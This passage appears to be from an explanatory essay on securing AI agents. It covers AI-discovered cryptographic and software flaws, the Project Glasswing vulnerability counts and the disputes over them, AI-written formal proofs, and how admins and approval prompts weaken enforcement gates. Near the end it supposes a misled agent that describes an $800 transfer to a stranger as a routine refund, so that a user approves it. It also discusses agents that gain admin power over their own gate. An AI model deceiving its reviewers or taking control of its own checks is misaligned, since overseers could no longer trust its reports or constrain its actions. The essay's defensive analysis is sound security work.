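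The new algorithms depend on conjectures too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack affected no production system, and weaknesses should be found before adoption, as this one was. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), considers this an ideal time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography, unless AI undermines all the hard problems at once. Signatures would be among the last to be broken, because they can be built from hash functions alone, which need a weaker assumption than public-key encryption does.

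### Models find flaws faster than people fix them

A check based on sound mathematics can still fail if the code that implements it is wrong. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge certificates without breaking the signature scheme itself. Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, and the developers have since fixed it.

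Project Glasswing gives companies and open-source developers access to that model so they can find flaws before attackers do. When the project began in April, Anthropic (2026) announced that the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. By late May, about 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software.

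Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had rated them. Of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic reported to developers, 75 had been fixed. Many of the reports were recent, but some developers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

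Outsiders disagree about what has happened since. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by early November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts part of this criticism but objects that VulnCheck misread some figures and that outsiders cannot see what the partners fix in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives newer figures of 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, with 629 confirmed fixes. The two counts evidently use different definitions, but most flaws remain open in both.

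Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, doubts that Mythos is better at this than other models and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. If other models are as good, anyone who relies on unverified enforcement code is at greater risk, because more people can search that code for flaws. A company should assume that an ordinary gate on an ordinary operating system contains faults that a current model could find, and that the agent behind the gate may be built on such a model.

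The owner of a small gate can search its few hundred lines with the same models and fix any flaws immediately, an advantage over the volunteers who maintain large open-source projects. According to Anthropic, customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. But flaws may remain even when a search finds no more.

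### Cheaper proofs

A proof can show that a whole class of faults is absent, but proofs about software have taken a lot of work. The seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of C. At that rate, a 500-line gate would need about 11,500 lines of proof and a little over a year of an expert's time. That is too much for most software teams, though some of the seL4 effort went into tools that others can reuse.

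Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge had released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line Lean proof as correct. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that computer checks also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines. Nobody has to read such a proof line by line, because a small trusted checker verifies it, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed for programs written by AI.

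Language models have also written proofs about code. *AutoVerus* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) used them on 150 small verification tasks in Rust, a language often used for systems software. The models succeeded on more than 90%, over half of them within 30 seconds or three calls to the model. These tasks were far smaller than a kernel, but the models were much weaker than today's. A verified gate of a few hundred lines now looks practical, while a verified general-purpose operating system looks much less so.

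Writing down what to prove is still difficult. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, in terms that mathematicians have used for more than a century. The specification of seL4 takes about 4,900 lines, and a mistake in it would produce a valid proof of the wrong claim. The refund rule is closer to the Riemann hypothesis in length, but its specification still has to cover negative amounts, simultaneous requests and payments that time out. A model that writes both the specification and the proof could omit one of these cases, and the checker would still accept the proof.

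Proofs about code also don't make the other layers more secure. A machine-checked signature library can rule out the kind of fault found in wolfSSL, but if the signature scheme is mathematically weak, a correct implementation will have the same weakness.

### People who can change the rules

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes three ways people can defeat a sound design. A developer may introduce a fault into the monitor, an administrator may write a policy that permits too much, and a user may approve a request without understanding it.

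An administrator who can edit the policy can suspend any rule in it, so an accurate invariant has to include that exception. "No refund exceeds the price" becomes "no refund exceeds the price unless an administrator changes the rule". A company can narrow the exception by requiring two people to sign each change and waiting a day before it takes effect. It also has to count as an administrator any agent that in effect has an administrator's power, such as a coding agent that can merge changes into the gate's source code or read an administrator's password from a file.

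Approval prompts fail more gradually, as users come to accept them by habit. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Two equally careful reviewers who decided independently would stop about 25%, so adding a second reviewer would still let most of them through. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because each reviewer might rely on the other to look carefully.

The number of prompts matters as much as the number of reviewers. At the rate Waghmare and Sufi's gate produced them, a company with 1,000 ordinary runs a day would get about 1,600 prompts, and a reviewer who spent ten seconds on each would need almost four and a half hours. Exact rules can decide most of these cases automatically, which leaves the reviewer enough time to read the rest.

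The user must also see the real action. If the model writes the description in the prompt, a misled model can describe an $800 transfer to a stranger as a routine refund, and the user will approve the transfer based on that description. The gate should therefore generate the prompt from the tool call itself, including the recipient and amount, and carry out exactly that call once the user agrees. The software that displays the prompt is then also part of the trusted base.
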